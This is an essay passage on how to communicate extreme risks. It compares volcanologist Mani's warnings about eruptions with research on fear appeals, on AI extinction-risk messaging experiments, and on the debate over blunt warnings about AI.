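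Another difference is that some of the companies warning about advanced AI are also developing it, whereas volcano observatories do not create the hazard they monitor. Listeners may take a company's warning as an advertisement for a powerful product, or as a bid for rules that would burden smaller rivals. They may also find it more believable, since firms do not usually call their own products dangerous. A communicator who quotes a developer should mention its financial interest and look for a source without one.

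People on St Vincent could protect themselves by leaving the north of the island. Individuals have few comparable steps to take against a worldwide AI disaster, which limits efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can carry it out. Members of the public can support a law or question a candidate, but this won't make them noticeably safer right away. Officials and company staff can do more, such as requiring a test, delaying a release or opening talks with a competitor, so the rule of telling people exactly what to do is easiest to follow when addressing them.

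People can't prevent a volcanic eruption, but they can change how they build AI, so warnings about AI could do more good. They could also backfire. In Intelligence Rising, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leading country from deploying its system. A briefing that stresses how powerful AI will become might persuade a real government to race harder. Briefers should ask officials, before and after the briefing, whether they would prefer to slow development down or to catch up.

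## Whether frightening messages motivate people or turn them away

Mani has co-written two widely reported warnings about volcanoes. In 2021 she asked people to think less about gigantic eruptions, but in 2022 she warned about the danger they pose. Neither was about AI, but they show how she words her own messages about extreme risks.

### Two warnings about volcanoes

Volcanologists rank eruptions on the volcanic explosivity index (VEI), which runs up to 8. For the eruptions discussed here, each step means roughly ten times more erupted material. Researchers studying global catastrophes have usually focused on eruptions of VEI 7 or 8. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that eruptions of VEI 3 to 6 could also cause a global catastrophe, depending on where they happened. They named seven "pinch points", regions where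 shipping lanes, submarine cables, air routes or vital factories are concentrated near active volcanoes.

Their main example is Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, a VEI 4 eruption that closed European airspace in 2010 and cost the world economy about US$5 billion. Pinatubo's 1991 eruption was 100 times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 money. The comparison leaves out deaths, but it shows that an eruption's size doesn't reliably predict its cost.

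| Pinch point | What is concentrated there | What an eruption could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | TSMC, maker of over 90% of the most advanced computer chips | Ash could close Taipei's port and cut power to the factories |
| China–North Korea border | Busy air routes, such as Seoul to Tokyo | Ash from Mount Paektu could disrupt flights and shipping |
| Luzon Strait | A major shipping lane and at least 17 submarine cables | Underwater landslides and tsunamis could break the cables |
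| Strait of Malacca | 40% of global trade | Ash could hold up ships and aircraft |
| Mediterranean | The route to the Suez Canal, and cables linking several continents | A tsunami could damage ports and cables |
| North Atlantic | Over 3 million airline seats a year between London and New York | Ash from Iceland could ground flights |
| Pacific Northwest | Seattle's airports and seaports | Mudflows and ash could close them |

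The Luzon entry has a precedent in a 2006 earthquake, which set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables. Repairing them took 11 ships 49 days. Other entries rely on modelled scenarios, such as one in which a VEI 6 eruption of Mount Rainier costs up to $7.63 trillion in lost output over five years. The article gives no probability for an eruption at any of the seven places.

In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement of the article, Mani said people needed to move away from thinking about "colossal eruptions destroying the world". She called that concern valid but said smaller eruptions that disrupt critical systems were more probable. The article adds a practical reason for this shift, since people can do little to prevent a super-eruption but can make cables, ports and supply chains less fragile. Newspapers still made the smaller eruptions sound frightening, and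 the Daily Mail's headline described "TSUNAMIS" smashing cable networks.

A year later, *Huge volcanic eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022), a comment in *Nature*, addressed the larger eruptions. According to the University of Cambridge's news release, Mani and Mike Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham, called the world "woefully underprepared" and the lack of investment "reckless". Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six, which she called "a roll of the dice".

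The figure comes from traces of sulphur in ancient ice, which suggest that such an eruption happens about once every 625 years, or an average of 0.16 times per century. One in six is the chance of the eruption, not of the end of civilisation. The last eruption of this size, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and led to famine and epidemics elsewhere, but humanity recovered. In *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, a series of online posts, Cassidy and Mani give the same odds for "significant global impacts", a phrase that describes a global catastrophic risk.

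Cassidy and Mani also proposed specific actions. Researchers know the locations of only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years, so they could search for the rest. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, so governments could pay for more instruments and a dedicated satellite. Cassidy and Mani also wanted more public education, and research on how to counter the particles that cool the climate and how to manipulate magma underground.

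The two warnings are mostly consistent. Smaller eruptions can be far more frequent even if the chance of a huge one is one in six, and in both articles much of the damage spreads through trade and supply networks. But the tone changed between 2021, when Mani turned readers' attention away from the largest eruptions, and 2022, when she and Cassidy called it a "broad misconception" that the risk of major eruptions is low.

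Doom framing means presenting a risk mainly through its worst outcome, with little about what can be done. The 2022 comment is alarming but doesn't fit that definition, because it also proposes remedies. Mani tried to make the least plausible one believable by pointing out that deflecting asteroids had also seemed inconceivable until NASA set up an office for planetary defence in 2016. But nearly all the remedies are for governments and scientists to carry out. Someone who read only The Times' headline, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives as "One in six chance of a massive volcanic eruption this century", would have learned about the threat but none of the remedies.

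### The case that doom framing backfires

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by arousing fear. The usual explanation of why some fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte developed from earlier theories. As *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains, the model predicts a person's response from the balance between two beliefs:

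- Perceived threat combines severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to me).
- Perceived efficacy combines response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (whether I can do it).

When threat and efficacy are both high, people try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or getting vaccinated. When threat is high but efficacy is low, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, rejecting the message and playing down the danger as typical results.

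Applied to doom framing, the argument has four steps:

1. A doom message makes the threat seem severe and personal.
2. It leaves people believing that nothing they can do would help.
3. People in that state manage their fear and neglect the danger.
4. They therefore do less about the danger than if nobody had warned them.

The last step is the hardest to establish. A doom message backfires only if it works worse than saying nothing, and it could easily work better than that but less well than a message that offers a remedy.

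Research on other subjects gives little evidence that frightening messages backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled half a century of experiments, with 248 separate samples and over 27,000 people. Dolores Albarracín, one of the team, told the University of Illinois that for fear appeals there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy message and stressed susceptibility, according to Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say*. Including a remedy therefore makes a frightening message more effective, but omitting it does not seem to do the harm that the model predicts.

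There are reasons to be cautious about this. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín notes that many of the studies compared more frightening content with less frightening content, rather than frightened people with calm ones. She also advises against relying on fear alone, and says that training people in the skills they need will usually work better. Role-play, which Mani has used for AI, is one way to give people practice. Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour, in which a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccine.

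Vaccination is also an easy case for efficacy, because anyone who wants protection can get the injection. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from a worldwide AI disaster. If fear control happens anywhere, it ought to happen in response to messages about AI risk, so the AI experiments are a fairer test.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Johanna ran the experiment closest to this question for a master's dissertation at Oxford and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

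The fear article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among people who read the fear article, 9% rated existential risk from AI "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

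All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, as the model predicts, and so were readers who felt afraid. The fear article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who read the fear or hope article were also more inclined than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it.

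This is evidence against the strong version of the argument, because the fear article was close to pure doom framing and its readers were more willing to act than people who had read nothing. But Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. There was only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing could explain the differences. Participants also reported what they intended to do, minutes after reading, and not what they later did.

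Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about extinction messages. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages and asking which would make them most likely and which least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Existential risk came last among the six themes.

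Messages about jobs scored highest overall, messages about children also scored well, and messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice can rank messages, but it can't show whether any of them works, because some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The test also had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't detect a backfire. Three messages per theme is a small sample, and a single unpopular message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme.

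Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with things unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms shape responses to messages about AI. The third idea fits their data best. For jobs and children, messages that stressed the risk did better than appeals to consensus, so respondents were not simply recoiling from bad news. Existential risk seems to lack a connection to anything familiar. Mani makes a similar point when she remarks that people see climate change as remote.

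They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which complicates their view because they credit it with influencing public opinion and policy. They argue that it had this effect because viewers knew the images of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a terrifying message can mobilise people when they can picture the event, but AI's worst outcomes are hard to picture.

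The Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a test of a very blunt message. Kestin and Soares found that the share of people who strongly agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

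The attendees were self-selected and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The results also include only people who filled in surveys both before and after the talk, which leaves out forty who filled in only the first. If the message put any of them off so badly that they left or ignored the second survey, the results don't show it.

None of these studies varied threat and efficacy separately, as a proper test of the model requires. A researcher could write four versions of one message, with a mild or a grave threat and with or without a believable response, and add a control group that sees no message. Counting how many people in each group wrote to their representative over the next month would show whether doom framing is worse than no message or only worse than a message that offers a believable response.

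### Whether extinction headlines crowd out present harms

Another worry is that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

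Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

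Reading existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones. The only sign that existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in May, when those who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, with a larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

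This is the strongest of the AI studies because it is large, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and they repeated their own tests. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones. But reading five headlines is limited exposure, and a person can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, while a ministry with one AI team has to choose what the team works on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

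### The dispute over blunt warnings

Mani does not appear to have taken a side in print on whether people should talk bluntly about extinction from AI. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay by Nate Soares, is one of the clearest defences of doing so. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote the study of the Harvard event.

Soares argues first from honesty. A speaker who believes that AI could kill everyone, but talks to officials only about some smaller danger, misleads them about what the speaker thinks. Soares adds that people notice the mismatch. His example is SB 1047, a failed Californian bill that by his account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Its supporters feared extinction, but he asks why they would propose annual reports if the danger was that grave. Politicians took the bill for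 ordinary interference in a growing industry.

Soares's argument is stronger than the efficacy research might suggest. People have little reason to think a remedy would work if it looks far too small for the danger, so a message that softens the threat and shrinks the remedy may be weaker on both counts. Soares defends frank content, but he agrees that an arrogant tone can annoy people.

His evidence is weaker than his argument. He reports that five of about seven national security professionals approached about the book praised it strongly, and that an elected official at a dinner was more worried than the campaigners were willing to sound. But most of the famous people he emailed without an introduction did not reply, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly. Nobody offered the same readers a milder book for comparison. A friend of his who co-wrote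 the bill pointed out that frankness working in 2025 does not show it would have worked in 2023.

Critics of extinction talk can appeal to honesty too, because a speaker who presents extinction as nearly certain without mentioning how far experts disagree misleads the audience. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the average was 16.2%. A 5% chance of extinction would still be appalling, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey.

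Their other main argument is that focusing on a speculative disaster may draw attention away from identifiable people who are being harmed now. In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, quotes a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That is reassuring, although attention to present harms might have grown faster without such talk.

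Some critics also distrust the messengers. Hoes and Gilardi describe a common complaint that talk of speculative future dangers suits technology companies. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that as AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth.

Both sides could accept a message in which the speaker gives their real estimate, says how uncertain it is, and proposes a response large enough for the risk. This is hard because framing can make the same number look large or small. In *Communicating (Existential) Risks Responsibly (CCCR2018)*, a talk at a CSER conference, Freeman (2019) suggested a "risk ladder", which places a rare event among more familiar ones so that people can compare them. A huge eruption could go on such a ladder because ice cores give some idea of how often one happens.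 The figures for AI are opinions, and they differ so much that AI would have to span several rungs.
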